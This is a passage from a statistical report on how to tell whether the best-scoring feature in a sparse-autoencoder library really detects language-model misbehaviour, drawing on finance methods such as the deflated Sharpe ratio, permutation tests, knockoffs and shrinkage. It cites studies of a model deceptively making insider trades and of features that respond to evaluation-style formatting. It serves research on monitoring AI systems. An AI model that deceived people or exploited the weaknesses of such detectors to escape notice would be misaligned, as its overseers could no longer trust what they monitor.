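SR₀ = √V × E[max]

SR is the strategy's Sharpe ratio per period, T is the number of periods, and V is the variance of the Sharpe ratios across all trials. E[max] is the expected maximum from the previous section, and Φ converts the result into a probability. Researchers usually require a DSR of at least 0.95.

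The denominator corrects for returns that do not follow a bell curve. Skewness is negative for a strategy with occasional large losses, and kurtosis measures how common extreme returns are (3 for a bell curve). Both can make a Sharpe ratio less reliable than it looks. *The Sharp Razor* (López de Prado, 2017) gives the example of a fund with an annual Sharpe ratio of 1.59 over two years of monthly returns. If those returns followed a bell curve, the formula with SR₀ set to zero would give a probability of 0.982. The fund's actual skewness of −2.4 and kurtosis of 10.2 lower it to 0.913.

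Gencay (2026), in *What survives honest evaluation?*, applied the formula to strategies for trading large American stocks. The language model GPT-4.1 proposed 100 strategies, and the system logged every one it evaluated. Including a few reference strategies, the log contained 102 trials, which gave an SR₀ of 1.21. The best strategy had an annual Sharpe ratio of 1.69 between 2017 and 2021, but its DSR was 0.86, below the required 0.95. Over the next four years, its Sharpe ratio was 0.18.

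Bonferroni's method would have accepted that strategy. A Sharpe ratio of 1.69 over five years gives a t-statistic of about 3.8, and multiplying its p-value by 102 gives about 0.016. The DSR is harder to pass because a DSR of 0.95 requires good evidence that the strategy's true ratio is higher than the luckiest useless strategy's measured one, while Bonferroni's method requires only a score that useless strategies would rarely reach. Similarly, the detector with an AUROC of 0.80 passes Bonferroni with an adjusted p-value of 0.015, but its score is only 0.87 standard deviations above the expected best useless score of 0.75, which corresponds to a DSR of roughly 0.81. By this rough calculation, a library of useless features would pass the DSR test in only about one search in 10,000, so the 0.95 threshold is far stricter than the 5% error rate it seems to imply.

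With little data, the threshold SR₀ can be too high for any strategy to pass. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026) logged 545 trials and had 139 days of test data. For one of its strategies, SR₀ was 0.26 per day, equivalent to an annual Sharpe ratio of about 4, and none of the strategies came close to passing. The threshold also depends on the choice of N. *Equity Strategy Backtesting* (2026) uses an estimate of the number of independent trials rather than the raw count, which lowers the threshold when many trials are variations on one idea.

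No version of the formula can detect contaminated data. Gencay planted a strategy that used the next day's return. It had a Sharpe ratio of 34.7 and a DSR of 1.00, and it did even better in the later period, because the leak was there too. The features that Bricken and colleagues found responding to academic formatting would also pass, since they did separate the two groups of transcripts.

### Repeating the whole search on shuffled labels

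Bonferroni's method remains valid when features overlap, but it charges for every near-copy as a separate test. A permutation test avoids the problem by measuring how well luck does in this particular library with these particular transcripts:

1. Run the search and record the best score.
2. Shuffle the labels, so that any real connection between features and misbehaviour disappears.
3. Repeat the entire search on the shuffled labels and record the best score again, whichever feature it comes from.
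4. Do this a thousand times or more.
5. Count how often a shuffled search did at least as well as the real one. Add one to that count and to the number of shuffles, and divide the first by the second to get the adjusted p-value.

Shuffling changes only the labels, so near-copies, dead features and rarely active ones don't inflate the correction, and the test doesn't assume a normal distribution. It can also account for choices that no formula can count. If the team chose the best of four layers and three pooling rules, it has to repeat that choice after every shuffle. Shuffling the labels only for the final winner would treat that feature as the only one tried.

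The shuffling must keep each scenario's transcripts together. In the earlier example of 40 scenarios with 50 transcripts each, the best useless feature would reach an AUROC of about 0.78 if the correlation within a scenario was 0.5. If the team shuffled the labels of the 2,000 transcripts individually, the best feature in each shuffled search would typically reach only about 0.56, so a useless feature would look highly significant. The team should give all 50 transcripts from a scenario the same shuffled label. If each scenario has a misbehaving and a normal version, the team should instead swap the two labels at random within each scenario.

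The permutation test also shows when there are too few scenarios. With three scenarios of each kind, there are only 20 ways to assign the labels, so the p-value cannot fall below 0.05 however many transcripts the team generates. For single features, the test needs only modest computation, because the team can store one pooled score per feature and transcript and re-rank the features without running the language model again.

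*A Reality Check for Data Snooping* (White, 2000) applies the same idea to finance, testing whether the best of many strategies really beats a benchmark. Because a history of returns has no labels to shuffle, the test resamples the real history to generate artificial ones, adjusts them so that no strategy has a true advantage, and records the best result in each. *Data-Snooping, Technical Trading Rule Performance, and the Bootstrap* (Sullivan, Timmermann and White, 1998) applies the test to trading rules based on past prices, judging the best rule against the full set from which it came.

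White's test applies only to the winner. Joseph Romano and Michael Wolf extended it to find the other good strategies. Their procedure accepts every strategy that scores above a threshold, removes those from the set, recalculates the threshold for the rest, and repeats until no more pass. The threshold falls at each step because fewer candidates remain. Holm's method also relaxes its threshold in steps, but it doesn't take the correlations between strategies into account. For a feature library, the Romano-Wolf procedure would return every feature that passes, including near-copies.

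### Knockoffs

Another approach looks for features that add information the others lack. *Panning for Gold* (2016) introduced Model-X knockoffs, which give every feature a synthetic decoy. The decoys have the same correlations with one another and with the other features as the originals do, but they are built without the labels, so they can contain no information about misbehaviour beyond what the original features contain.

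1. Train a classifier on the features and decoys together.
2. For each feature, calculate W, the size of the feature's weight minus the size of its decoy's weight.
3. Accept the features with W of at least τ, where τ is the smallest value of t that satisfies

(1 + number of features with W ≤ −t) / (number of features with W ≥ t) ≤ q

Here q is the target false discovery rate. A useless feature is equally likely to score above or below its decoy, so the number of features far below zero estimates how many useless ones lie equally far above zero.

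Enkhbayar was the first to apply knockoffs to sparse autoencoder features. He used a library of 32,768 features for Pythia-70M, a small open language model, and looked for those that distinguish positive from negative film reviews in 4,096 labelled sentences. He kept only the 512 features with the highest average activation, and the method selected 129 of them at a 10% target. The formula implies that at most 11 features scored below their decoys by at least the margin required for selection.

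Enkhbayar says that the method controls false discoveries without assuming that the features follow a bell curve. But he draws his decoys from a multivariate bell curve that matches the features' averages and correlations. Sparse autoencoder features don't fit such a curve, because they are never negative and most are zero most of the time. One of his best features is active on only 5% of sentences, while its decoy varies continuously across all of them. The guarantee requires decoys that are statistically interchangeable with the original features, and his are not. The actual false discovery rate might therefore be above or below 10%, and the experiment cannot show which.

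The results come from a single random seed, and another draw of the random decoys would give a somewhat different list. The only measure of performance is 77.4% accuracy on the training sentences, so there is no evidence that the 129 features work on new reviews. Enkhbayar writes that researchers can report that at most 10% of the 129 are false, but the false discovery rate is an average over many repetitions, so any one list may contain more. He calls the features with the most negative values of W "actively misleading", but useless features are expected to produce such values by chance, and the method uses those values to set the threshold.

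The filter that reduced 32,768 features to 512 did not use the labels, so it does not by itself create false finds. But it favours features that are active often or strongly. Two of the ten best features were active on only 5% and 6.5% of sentences, so the discarded 98% of the library may have included other rare and useful ones. Enkhbayar acknowledges this risk. It is serious for misbehaviour, because a feature for something a model rarely does will have a low average activation on ordinary text.

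He needed the filter because he estimated the correlations between features from the same 4,096 sentences. In principle, knockoffs do not require such a filter. *Panning for Gold* sets no limit on the number of features relative to labelled examples, as long as the features' distribution is known. A team can learn that distribution from millions of unlabelled texts, provided they resemble the labelled transcripts.

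Knockoffs are awkward for choosing a single detector for two reasons. A genuine feature may not be selected because another feature carries the same information. Also, because of the 1 in the numerator, only a list of at least ten features can meet a 10% target. So if the only useful feature in a library is one excellent deception feature, the method will almost always return an empty list.

### Genuine detectors that fail the test

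With 50 transcripts per group and 65,536 features, a feature needs a measured AUROC of about 0.79 to pass Bonferroni's method at the 5% level. By a rough calculation, a detector with a true AUROC of 0.75 would pass less than a quarter of the time. In this example, the low pass rate is mostly due to the small sample, since with 100 transcripts per group the threshold falls to 0.70 and the same detector would pass about nine times in ten.

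Some corrections also miss more genuine strategies than others. Chordia, Goyal and Saretto (2018), in *Anomalies and Multiple Hypothesis Testing*, simulated strategies with the statistical properties of real ones and varied how many were genuine. Bonferroni, Holm and BHY all kept false finds under control, but their thresholds were so high that they missed many genuine strategies. BHY did better without its safety factor c(M), as did a procedure of Romano and Wolf's that limits the share of false finds. Both methods lower their thresholds when the data contain many genuine effects. On real data, Chordia and colleagues rely mainly on Romano and Wolf's procedure because it takes account of the correlations between strategies. Harvey and Liu prefer BHY because it is safe under any kind of correlation, though this safety also causes it to miss many genuine strategies.

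One alternative is to apply a lenient threshold first and then test the surviving features on fresh data. Harvey and Liu warn that splitting the data leaves a shorter first sample, which misses genuine strategies before they can reach the second. Splitting also makes the detector above easier to miss. Suppose a team has 100 transcripts per group, uses half of them to pick the 20 best features, and applies Bonferroni's method to those 20 on the other half. A feature with a true AUROC of 0.75 would pass both stages about 75% of the time, against roughly 90% for a single strict test on all the transcripts. However, the search does not inflate scores from the second half, as it does those from the single test.

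Measuring how often a selection rule is right requires candidates whose true status is known. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) tested a common rule that accepts a feature if it is unusually active where a particular word comes next. The rule rejected all 16 useless features it was given. The study then took 405 features that the rule had accepted and removed each one's contribution from the model's activations. This damaged the model's predictions of the associated word more than its other predictions in only 45% of cases. The figure was 0.5% for control features with similar activity, so the rule does carry information, but its success in rejecting useless features gave little indication of how many accepted features would pass the removal test.

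Zheng (2026), in *On the Boundary of Admission Gates*, also planted genuine signals. Each simulation had 40 artificial trading strategies, five of them with a real edge. Zheng compared a policy of always adopting the strategy with the best Sharpe ratio to a gate. The gate adopts the best strategy that passes four checks, including a DSR of at least 0.95, and adopts nothing if none passes. Zheng ran 400 simulations at each of four signal strengths.

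| Typical t-statistic of a genuine strategy | False adoptions when always taking the best | Simulations in which the gate adopted anything | False adoptions with the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.72 | 59% | 1.7% | 40% |
| 1.44 | 24% | 4.7% | 0% |
| 2.87 | 1% | 60% | 0% |
| 5.74 | 0% | 100% | 0% |

At a t-statistic of 1.44, taking the best strategy was right three times in four, but the gate rejected nearly everything. At 2.87, taking the best strategy was almost never wrong, but the gate still adopted nothing in 40% of simulations. In the weakest case, the gate made only a handful of adoptions and 40% of them were false, although Zheng writes in the abstract that gates eliminate false discoveries when signals are weak.

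Zheng also tested whether the gate does more than reduce the number of adoptions. A third policy picked the best strategy but adopted it at random, at the same rate as the gate. In the weakest case, all of its few adoptions were false, and Zheng credits the gate with an improvement of 60 percentage points. But random adoption cannot change the expected share of false finds, which should have stayed at 59%. The 100% was due to chance in a tiny sample, and a fairer estimate of the improvement is about 19 points, though that is also very uncertain.

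Zheng concludes that gates only add overhead once genuine signals have a t-statistic above about 2.5. That threshold comes from a search of 40 candidates, where the highest t-statistic among the 35 useless ones is about 2.1. In a library of 65,536 features, chance alone produces a maximum of about 4.3, so a correction would remain useful for much stronger signals.

The most troubling failure in Zheng's study came from the choice of baseline. In simulations built on real market data, the checks at first used each strategy's total return instead of its return above the market's. The market's swings were about three times as large as the strategies' own and hid the signal. The checks rejected everything, including genuine strategies with a t-statistic of 4, and their output looked the same as if there had been nothing to find. Detector searches can fail in the same way. If a feature's strength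 depends mostly on the scenario, comparing all misbehaving transcripts with all normal ones may hide a real difference that would be obvious within each scenario. Planting an artificial feature with a known effect, and checking that the procedure finds it, would reveal the problem before the team concludes that its library contains no detector.

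## Estimating how much of the winner's score is real

A haircut AUROC measures how strong the evidence for a detector is. Before relying on the detector, a team also needs to estimate how well it will separate new transcripts that contain misbehaviour from those that don't. Financial economists took both approaches when they tried to establish how many published anomalies were real. Some counted the anomalies that failed a strict test, while others estimated how much of the average anomaly's return was luck. They reached nearly opposite conclusions from overlapping lists of anomalies.

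### Why one study finds 35% and another 82%

Harvey, Liu and Zhu (2014), in *and the Cross-Section of Expected Returns*, collected 316 factors from 313 papers and worked out how high a t-statistic a new factor should need. The BHY method gave them a hurdle of 2.78 for a false discovery rate of 5% and 3.39 for 1%, while Bonferroni's gave 3.78. These figures assume that nobody had tried any other factors. By their estimate, 71% of all the factors that researchers had tried were missing from the published record, and allowing for those raised the 5% hurdle to 3.18. They therefore recommend a t-statistic above 3. They would accept a lower one for a factor derived from economic theory, but not one as low as 2. (The figure of 3 applies only to that literature. In a library of 65,536 useless features, about 177 would have a t-statistic beyond 3 in one direction or the other.)

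Hou, Xue and Zhang (2020), in *Replicating Anomalies*, rebuilt 452 anomalies with one set of methods. Of these, 65% fell short of a t-statistic of 1.96, and 82% of 2.78. The study's portfolios limit the influence of microcaps, very small companies that make up about 61% of stocks but only 3% of the market's value.

Jensen and colleagues worked from Hou, Xue and Zhang's list and reached a replication rate of 82.4%. They report the effect of each change separately, so readers can see where the difference comes from.

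| Step | Share of factors that replicate |
|---|---|
| Hou, Xue and Zhang's result | 35% |
| Longer sample, 15 added factors, different portfolio construction | 55.6% |
| Leave out factors that the original papers did not find significant | 61.3% |
| Test the return left after subtracting market exposure | 82.4% |
| Correct for multiple testing with BHY | 75.6% |
| Use a Bayesian model instead of BHY | 82.4% |
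| Apply the Bayesian model to 93 countries | 82.4% |

Correcting for multiple testing lowers the rate by less than seven points. Most of the gap comes from the second and fourth rows, which concern what to measure and which data to measure it on.

The fourth row changes the definition of an anomaly. Jensen and colleagues split a factor's return f in each period into a part that comes from exposure to the whole market and a part that does not:

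f = α + β × (market return) + ε

They test whether α, the average return that market exposure cannot explain, is positive. Hou, Xue and Zhang test the raw average of f. The two tests can give opposite results. One theory predicts that buying stocks with a low β and selling those with a high β should give a raw return near zero or below, but a positive α. If the raw return is near zero, Hou, Xue and Zhang count it as a failed replication, even though the theory predicts it. The raw return is still the right measure for someone who wants to know whether the portfolio made money.

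The third row raises the question of what counts as a failed replication. Chen and Zimmermann (2022) argue in *Publication Bias in Asset Pricing Research* that an anomaly cannot fail to replicate if nobody had found it significant. By their count, the original papers had clearly shown significance for only about 26% of Hou, Xue and Zhang's 452 strategies. Jensen and colleagues removed only 34 of 153 factors for lacking such evidence. Part of the difference arises because Hou, Xue and Zhang count one characteristic with holding periods of one, six and twelve months as three anomalies.

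Chen and Zimmermann attribute only about a third of the failures to the treatment of microcaps, because the failure rate was still 43% when Hou, Xue and Zhang gave small companies full influence. Jensen and colleagues find a replication rate of 77% even among the largest companies.

### Insignificant does not mean false

Chen and Zimmermann argue that Harvey and colleagues confused false findings with insignificant ones when they called most findings in the field probably false. A factor that fails a strict test has too little evidence to meet that standard, but it may still be genuine. Of the 296 significant factors in the published version of Harvey and colleagues' study, just over half (158) fail Bonferroni's method. Fewer than half fail the other methods, with 142 failing Holm's and 132 or 80 failing BHY, depending on whether the target is 1% or 5%.

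Chen and Zimmermann support this point with Harvey and colleagues' own statistical model of the factors. In simulations from that model, only 8.8% of the factors with a t-statistic above 1.96 are false. Raising the hurdle to 2.3 lowers the share to 5%, and raising it to 3.0 lowers it to 1%. But the hurdle of 3.0 also rejects the factors between 1.96 and 3.0, 81% of which are genuine. The same model can therefore justify a hurdle of 3.0 and imply that most published factors are real. The choice of hurdle depends on how many genuine factors one is willing to lose to avoid a false one. It is hard to estimate a hurdle precisely from the data. Chen and Zimmermann cite unpublished work by Chen that puts the standard error of such hurdles at about 1.0.

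To estimate the size of the bias, Chen and Zimmermann treat each reported return as the sum of a true effect, researchers' mistakes and sampling luck. They rebuilt 207 predictors by following the original papers and on average obtained the original t-statistics, so mistakes seem to matter little. Luck cannot explain most of the rest, because a useless factor has a t-statistic beyond 4 only about once in 16,000 tries, yet 74 of the 207 exceed 4. Chen and Zimmermann conclude that bias accounts for 10% to 15% of the returns in the original samples. Their earlier estimate, in *Publication Bias and the Cross-Section of Stock Returns* (2018), was 12% for 156 portfolios. Both estimates are compatible with the 26% fall that David McLean and Jeffrey Pontiff measured just after the original samples ended.

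These estimates rely on published factors and a model of the unpublished ones. As a check, Chen and Zimmermann use 18,113 strategies that Xuemin Yan and Lingling Zheng generated mechanically from accounting data, without selection by journals. About 30% had a t-statistic beyond 2, six times the share expected by chance. However, those portfolios weight every company equally, which favours the microcaps that Hou, Xue and Zhang distrust. When Chordia and colleagues ran a similar search that gave larger companies more weight, the share was between 10% and 20%.

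A bias of 10% to 15% also doesn't carry over to other kinds of financial prediction. Chen and Zimmermann also looked at forecasts of the whole stock market's return. Of 21 predictors that had seemed to work in real time, only 10 pointed in the same direction when other researchers rebuilt them, and none was significant at the 1% level. *The Corporate Bond Factor Replication Crisis* (Dickerson, Robotti and Rossetti, 2026) examined 108 corporate bond signals and found that most had no significant α once the data were corrected. Errors in recorded prices had affected both the signal and the return it was supposed to predict, and some researchers had filtered returns using information from the future. A detector team therefore has to estimate the bias from its own library.

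### Learning the discount from the whole library

Empirical Bayes shrinkage makes such an estimate. Suppose that each candidate's t-statistic is the sum of a true value θ and noise Z:

t = θ + Z

The noise follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. In the simplest model, the true values of all the candidates also follow a bell curve, with mean 0 and variance σ². The observed t-statistics then have variance V = σ² + 1. The best guess of θ from t is t times the covariance of the two divided by V. That covariance is σ², or V − 1, because the noise has no connection with θ. Therefore

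expected θ = (1 − 1/V) × t

The formula removes a fraction 1/V of every score. If all the candidates are useless, V is about 1 and almost nothing remains. If the scores vary much more than noise alone would cause, most of each score remains. For published factors, Chen and Zimmermann estimate a σ of about 3, which gives V = 10, so the formula removes 10% of each score. The method is called "empirical" because V is calculated from the candidates' scores, not from anyone's prior opinion.

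Applying shrinkage to features is this report's own idea. The earlier feature had a measured AUROC of 0.80 on 50 transcripts per group, which is 0.30 above chance. Shrinkage multiplies that 0.30 by 1 − 1/V.

| V across the library | Share of the excess removed | Estimated true AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0.50 |
| 1.5 | 67% | 0.60 |
| 2.25 | 44% | 0.67 |
| 9 | 11% | 0.77 |

Jensen and colleagues suggest thinking of the discount as extra data that show no effect. In the row with V = 2.25, shrinkage has the same effect as adding 40 transcripts to each group, with the feature scoring exactly 0.5 on the added transcripts. Those 40 matter less as the real data grow. With 500 transcripts per group from the same library, V would rise to about 13.6, and a measured 0.80 would shrink only to 0.78.

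Unlike the earlier corrections, this formula does not include the number of features searched, because V already reflects how common genuine effects are among the candidates. If the model is right, two features with the same score have the same expected true value, even if only one of them won a search. A larger library produces a higher winning score, and the formula reduces that score by a larger absolute amount.

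The simple formula's weak point is that it assumes true values follow a bell curve. With V = 9, the best of 65,536 features would need an AUROC above 1, so a winner at 0.80 could not have come from such a library. For a rare kind of misbehaviour, it is more realistic to assume that nearly all features are useless and a few are good. If one feature in 1,000 is genuine, and the true values of the genuine ones have a standard deviation of 3, the variance across the whole library is only 1.009, and the simple formula would shrink 0.80 to 0.50. A model that treats useless and genuine features as two groups gives the winner a 98% or so probability of being genuine, because a useless feature would almost never score 0.80, and estimates its AUROC at 0.76. The same model shrinks a measured 0.70 to 0.51, because useless features often score that well.

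This estimate depends most on how many genuine features the library contains. If there are only about seven, the estimate for the winner falls from 0.76 to 0.73, and if there is only one, it falls to 0.62. The number of genuine features is also the hardest quantity to estimate, because a team cannot easily tell whether a library of 65,536 features contains one or seven.

### Borrowing evidence from related candidates

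Jensen and colleagues use a more structured Bayesian model. They sort the 153 factors into 13 themes, such as value and momentum, and assume that factors in the same theme share part of their true α. The model shrinks each estimate towards those of related factors as well as towards zero. A strong factor in a weak theme therefore loses more of its estimated return, while agreement among related factors makes the estimates more precise. In the American data, shrinkage and the added precision happen to cancel out, so the replication rate returns to 82.4%.

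The model also shares information across countries. A factor based on yearly growth in companies' book equity had an estimated monthly α of 0.22% with American data alone, and 0.13% once the model included its weaker performance in other countries. Outside the United States, fewer factors pass an ordinary test, and many of those that do fail after the BHY correction. The high replication rate across 93 countries therefore depends partly on using evidence from one region to support factors in another. The rate also gives the largest stock markets the most weight.

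The best argument for the model is that the factors it accepted but the stricter BHY method rejected worked, on average, on later data. Jensen and colleagues formed a portfolio of these factors and followed each one only after the end of its original study. The portfolio's annual α was 0.93 times its annual volatility in the United States and 1.10 times elsewhere, with t-statistics above 5.

For detectors, related evidence helps only to the extent that its errors are independent. Jensen and colleagues' formula for two measurements of one true effect replaces the noise variance of a single measurement with that of the average of the two, which is (1 + ρ)/2 times as large if their errors have correlation ρ. The feature with a measured 0.80 and V = 2.25 had an estimate of 0.67. If it also scores 0.80 on an equally large set of new scenarios, the estimate rises to 0.71. If the second score instead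 comes from a near-copy of the feature on the same transcripts, with ρ = 0.9, the estimate hardly changes.

### A good ranking with the wrong numbers

Chen and Dim (2023), in *High-Throughput Asset Pricing*, tested shrinkage on 136,192 trading strategies that nobody had selected for their performance. The strategies were based on accounting ratios, past returns and ticker symbols. The ticker strategies bought and sold groups of stocks according to the alphabetical order of their symbols, which should predict nothing. Each year from 1983, Chen and Dim ranked all the strategies using the previous 20 years of data, once by raw Sharpe ratio and once by shrunken Sharpe ratio. For each ranking, they held an equal mix of the best strategies for one year.

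| Strategies held | Ranked by shrunken Sharpe ratio | Ranked by raw Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 5.70% a year (Sharpe ratio 1.46) | 5.72% a year (1.45) |
| Top 5% | 4.03% (1.34) | 3.72% (1.25) |
| Top 10% | 2.77% (1.16) | 2.61% (1.10) |

The correction made almost no difference to which strategies were chosen at the very top. Chen and Dim prove that raw and shrunken scores select the same strategies if all the scores are equally precise and all the strategies that pass the hurdle come from families with the same spread of true values. Shrinkage then leaves the order unchanged, as multiplying every score by the same fraction would. They consider these conditions natural when the samples are long, such as 300 months, the scores are t-statistics, and the hurdle is strict.

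The raw returns were still badly wrong about how large the effects were. The most extreme ticker strategies had returned up to 4% a year in the data used for selection, and shrinkage correctly reduced that to almost zero. For accounting strategies that weight companies by their value, shrinkage reduced returns of about −8% and +9% to −3% and +2%. The negative returns matter because investors can reverse a strategy that loses money. Accounting strategies that weight companies equally kept most of their returns after shrinkage, and up to 2004 they earned roughly what the model predicted. A team that reads only the raw scores might therefore pick a good strategy but greatly overestimate its returns.

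Even shrunken estimates can be too high. Chen and Dim list the 20 strategies with the highest predicted Sharpe ratios in three different years. The averages of the figures in their lists are below.

| Year of selection | Average predicted Sharpe ratio | Average achieved | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 | 1.34 | 0.86 | 1994–2003 |
| 2003 | 1.42 | 0.89 | 2004–2013 |
| 2013 | 1.18 | 0.19 | 2014–2020 |

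Many of the 20 are variations on one idea, such as growth in interest expense divided by assets, by liabilities or by equity, so each row contains far fewer than 20 independent tests. But the last row is a large miss, and it fits a wider decline: the top 1% returned 8.17% a year up to 2005 and 2.03% afterwards. Chen and Dim attribute the fall to information technology, which made company accounts and other data much easier to obtain. Their model assumed that the next year would resemble the previous 20, and shrinkage cannot correct for a change that is not yet in the data.

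Chen and Dim also checked how many good strategies the strict corrections would have discarded. They divided each of six families of strategies into 20 groups by past performance, and found five groups that went on to return at least 3% a year in either direction. Each group held roughly 1,000 to 1,500 strategies. BHY with a 1% target accepted one of the five groups, and with a 5% target it accepted two. The Romano-Wolf procedure that Chordia and colleagues recommend accepted three. (Chen and Dim write that it misses the majority of good groups, which does not match their own count.)

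A less strict method by the statistician John Storey accepted four candidates. It replaces BHY's safety factor, which is about 11 for the largest families here, with an estimate of the share of candidates that are useless. A useless candidate has a t-statistic between −1 and 1 about 68% of the time. If only 34% of all candidates fall in that range, at most about half can be useless, and the factor is 0.5. Like shrinkage, this method uses the whole set of candidates to set its strictness, but it does not estimate any candidate's true performance.

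### Features that are active at different rates

A detector team can safely take the feature with the highest AUROC and shrink its score afterwards only if the conditions behind Chen and Dim's result hold for features, and there are reasons to doubt that they do. The calculations in the rest of this section are this report's own.

AUROC scores don't meet the first condition, equal precision, because a rarely active feature has many tied zeros, which make its score less noisy. If q is the share of transcripts on which the feature is inactive, the standard correction for ties multiplies the noise by roughly √(1 − q³). With 50 transcripts in each group, this gives the following:

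| Transcripts on which the feature is active | SD of AUROC if useless | Highest possible AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 100 of 100 | 0.058 | 1.00 |
| 50 | 0.054 | 1.00 |
| 20 | 0.041 | 0.70 |
| 5 | 0.022 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 0.010 | 0.51 |

Unequal noise can reverse a ranking. Suppose one feature is active on every transcript and has an AUROC of 0.73, while another is active on 20 misbehaving transcripts and no normal ones and has an AUROC of 0.70. If true AUROCs vary by the same amount in both kinds of feature, and that amount gives V = 2.25 for the first kind, the estimated true AUROCs are 0.63 and 0.64, respectively. The second feature moves ahead because its score contains less noise. It may also be the better detector in practice, since it flagged 40% of the misbehaving transcripts without a false alarm.

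Dividing each AUROC by its own standard deviation gives t-statistics with equal noise, as in Chen and Dim's study. But the bell curve is a poor approximation for features that are rarely active. Chen and Dim had 240 months of returns for each score, while a feature here may be active on only five transcripts. If all five show misbehaviour, the bell curve gives a p-value of 0.023, while counting the possible arrangements gives 0.056.

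Adding more normal transcripts would not solve this problem. If n₁ is the number of misbehaving transcripts, the noise in the AUROC of a useless feature that is active on every transcript cannot fall below 1/√(12 n₁), however many normal transcripts the team adds. With 20 misbehaving transcripts, that limit is 0.065, which is higher than the noise with 50 transcripts in each group. A useless feature that is active on 5% of transcripts would be active on only one of the 20 on average.

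The second condition, that the leading candidates share one spread of true values, is also doubtful, because rarely active features have a much narrower range of possible AUROCs. A team could follow Chen and Dim, who estimated a separate model for each family of strategies, and group its features by how often they are active. The discount could then differ between groups, but the team would have fewer features from which to estimate each group's discount.

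Related transcripts cause a more dangerous error, because they make the scores of useless features vary more. In the earlier example of 20 scenarios per group with 50 transcripts each, a correlation of 0.1 within scenarios reduced 1,000 transcripts to the equivalent of 169. If the team calculates its t-statistics as though all 1,000 were independent, a library of useless features will have a V of about 5.9 instead of 1. The formula will treat most of that variation as real and keep 83% of every score. The best useless feature's measured AUROC of 0.63 would shrink only to 0.61.

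The team can fix this by measuring the variance of the noise instead of assuming it is 1. They can shuffle the labels by scenario many times, calculate the variance of the t-statistics after each shuffle, and average those variances. The fraction of the winner's score to remove is that average divided by V. If the average is also about 5.9, the formula correctly removes the whole score. The variance will differ between shuffles, and may differ a great deal if features overlap heavily. In that case, 65,536 features give a much less precise estimate of V than the same number of independent features would. A confound that affects many features, such as a difference in length between misbehaving and normal transcripts, would still raise V above the shuffled value, and shrinkage would count it as signal.

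Choosing a single feature is also riskier than holding the top 1%. Chen and Dim's top 1% contained 1,278 strategies, so a lucky useless one had little effect on the average. Doing the same with a library of 65,536 features would mean combining the best 655. A team that keeps only the winner could be left with a useless feature, and shrinkage cannot change which feature wins if all the scores are equally precise. In the earlier example, the useless feature at 0.75 would still rank above the genuine one at 0.70, though the lower estimates would give the team reason not to trust either.

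## Whether a convincing label or explanation makes a find more credible

In the earlier example with 50 transcripts in each group, a useless feature at 0.75 ranked above a genuine one at 0.70, and shrinkage could not change the order. Feature libraries often come with written labels, however. If the feature at 0.70 has the label "deception" and the one at 0.75 has the label "semicolons", most people would back the first. They would be right to do so if four premises hold:

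1. Someone fixed the label, and the list of labels that would count as relevant, before seeing any scores.
2. The label is accurate, so the feature is active on what the label describes.
3. The label describes the misbehaviour itself, not text about the misbehaviour.
4. Few features in the library share the label.

In that case the feature was a plausible detector before the test, and it needs less evidence than a feature picked from the whole library. Bayes' rule gives the size of the advantage:

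odds after the test = odds before the test × (chance of the score if genuine / chance of the score if useless)

The feature calculations in this section are this report's own. A measured AUROC of 0.70 is about 380 times as likely from a genuine feature, meaning one whose true AUROC is 0.70, as from a useless one. If the team knows only that one of its 65,536 features is genuine, a feature measured at 0.70 has a 0.6% chance of being that one. If the team knows that one of 20 features labelled "deception" is genuine, a feature with that label measured at 0.70 has a 95% chance. But if only one in 1,000 features with such labels is genuine, the chance falls to 28%.

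Bonferroni's method leads to the same conclusion. Multiplying the feature's p-value by 20 gives 0.011, while multiplying it by 65,536 gives a value above 1, which is capped at 1. The fourth premise matters because the advantage shrinks as more features share the label. Among 2,000 useless features with labels related to deception, the highest-scoring one would also reach about 0.70 by chance.

A team that trusts its labels can still search the rest of the library by allowing a 2.5% chance of a false find among the 20 labelled features and another 2.5% among all the others. A labelled feature then needs an AUROC of about 0.69. The threshold for the others rises only from 0.787 to 0.795, so the team loses little if the labels are worthless. The team could also shrink the labelled features' scores towards their group's average, as Chen and Dim did with families of trading strategies.

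### Labels that the team reads after the ranking

The first premise fails if a team ranks the features, reads the top feature's label and only then decides that it makes sense. The number of tests is then the number of features whose labels the team would also have found sensible, rather than 20. Nobody recorded that number, and it could be in the thousands.

Features that score well by chance also tend to have plausible labels, because the useless features that score highest are those that activate often. On transcripts about share trading, many of those will be features for finance. A finance label on the top-scoring feature is therefore roughly what one would expect whether or not it detects misbehaviour.

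DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *The Secret Agenda*, ran a search of this kind. They wrote 149 prompts by recombining phrases from an earlier experiment in which a language model plays a stock trader with inside information. They sorted the responses into those that made the trade, those that found it but did not make it, and refusals, which were the majority. Then they ranked about 65,000 features by the absolute difference in average activation between trades and refusals. They list four top features, with these labels:

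- Quantity fields in structured data
- Securities market regulation
- Financial trading transactions
- Trade execution code patterns

DeLeeuw and colleagues write that these four labels fit what one would expect of insider trading, and suggest that the library captures "meaningful ethical decision-making patterns". But three of the four describe trading in general. A response that makes a trade is likely to mention a quantity and an order, and a refusal is not, so the same features might be just as active on a legal trade. Comparing illegal trades with legal ones would test this, which comparing trades with refusals cannot do.

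The published method has no held-out set. Its heatmaps show the top features separating the two groups, but they use the same responses that determined the ranking, and the top features of any ranking will separate the groups that produced it. If 30 responses made the trade and 100 refused, for example, the best of 65,536 useless features would reach an AUROC of about 0.76. The prompts also share phrases, so they carry less information than 149 independent prompts would. The ranking favours features with large activations, because it uses the raw difference in means rather than dividing by the spread as Cohen's d does.

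### Published explanations and later stock returns

Economists have tested whether finds with a good explanation are more likely to hold up. Harvey and colleagues would accept a lower t-statistic for a factor derived from economic theory, a view many others in the field share. Chen, Lopez-Lira and Zimmermann (2022), in *Does Peer-Reviewed Research Help Predict Stock Returns?*, compared about 200 published predictors with predictors that had no explanation.

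They produced the second kind mechanically, by forming 29,315 ratios from 242 accounting and market variables. Each ratio divided either one variable by another or a variable's yearly change by the previous year's value of another. For each published predictor, they took every ratio with a t-statistic beyond 2 over the same years as the original study, which gave roughly 6,000 ratios per predictor. They rescaled all the strategies to return 1% a month in those years and tracked their returns afterwards.

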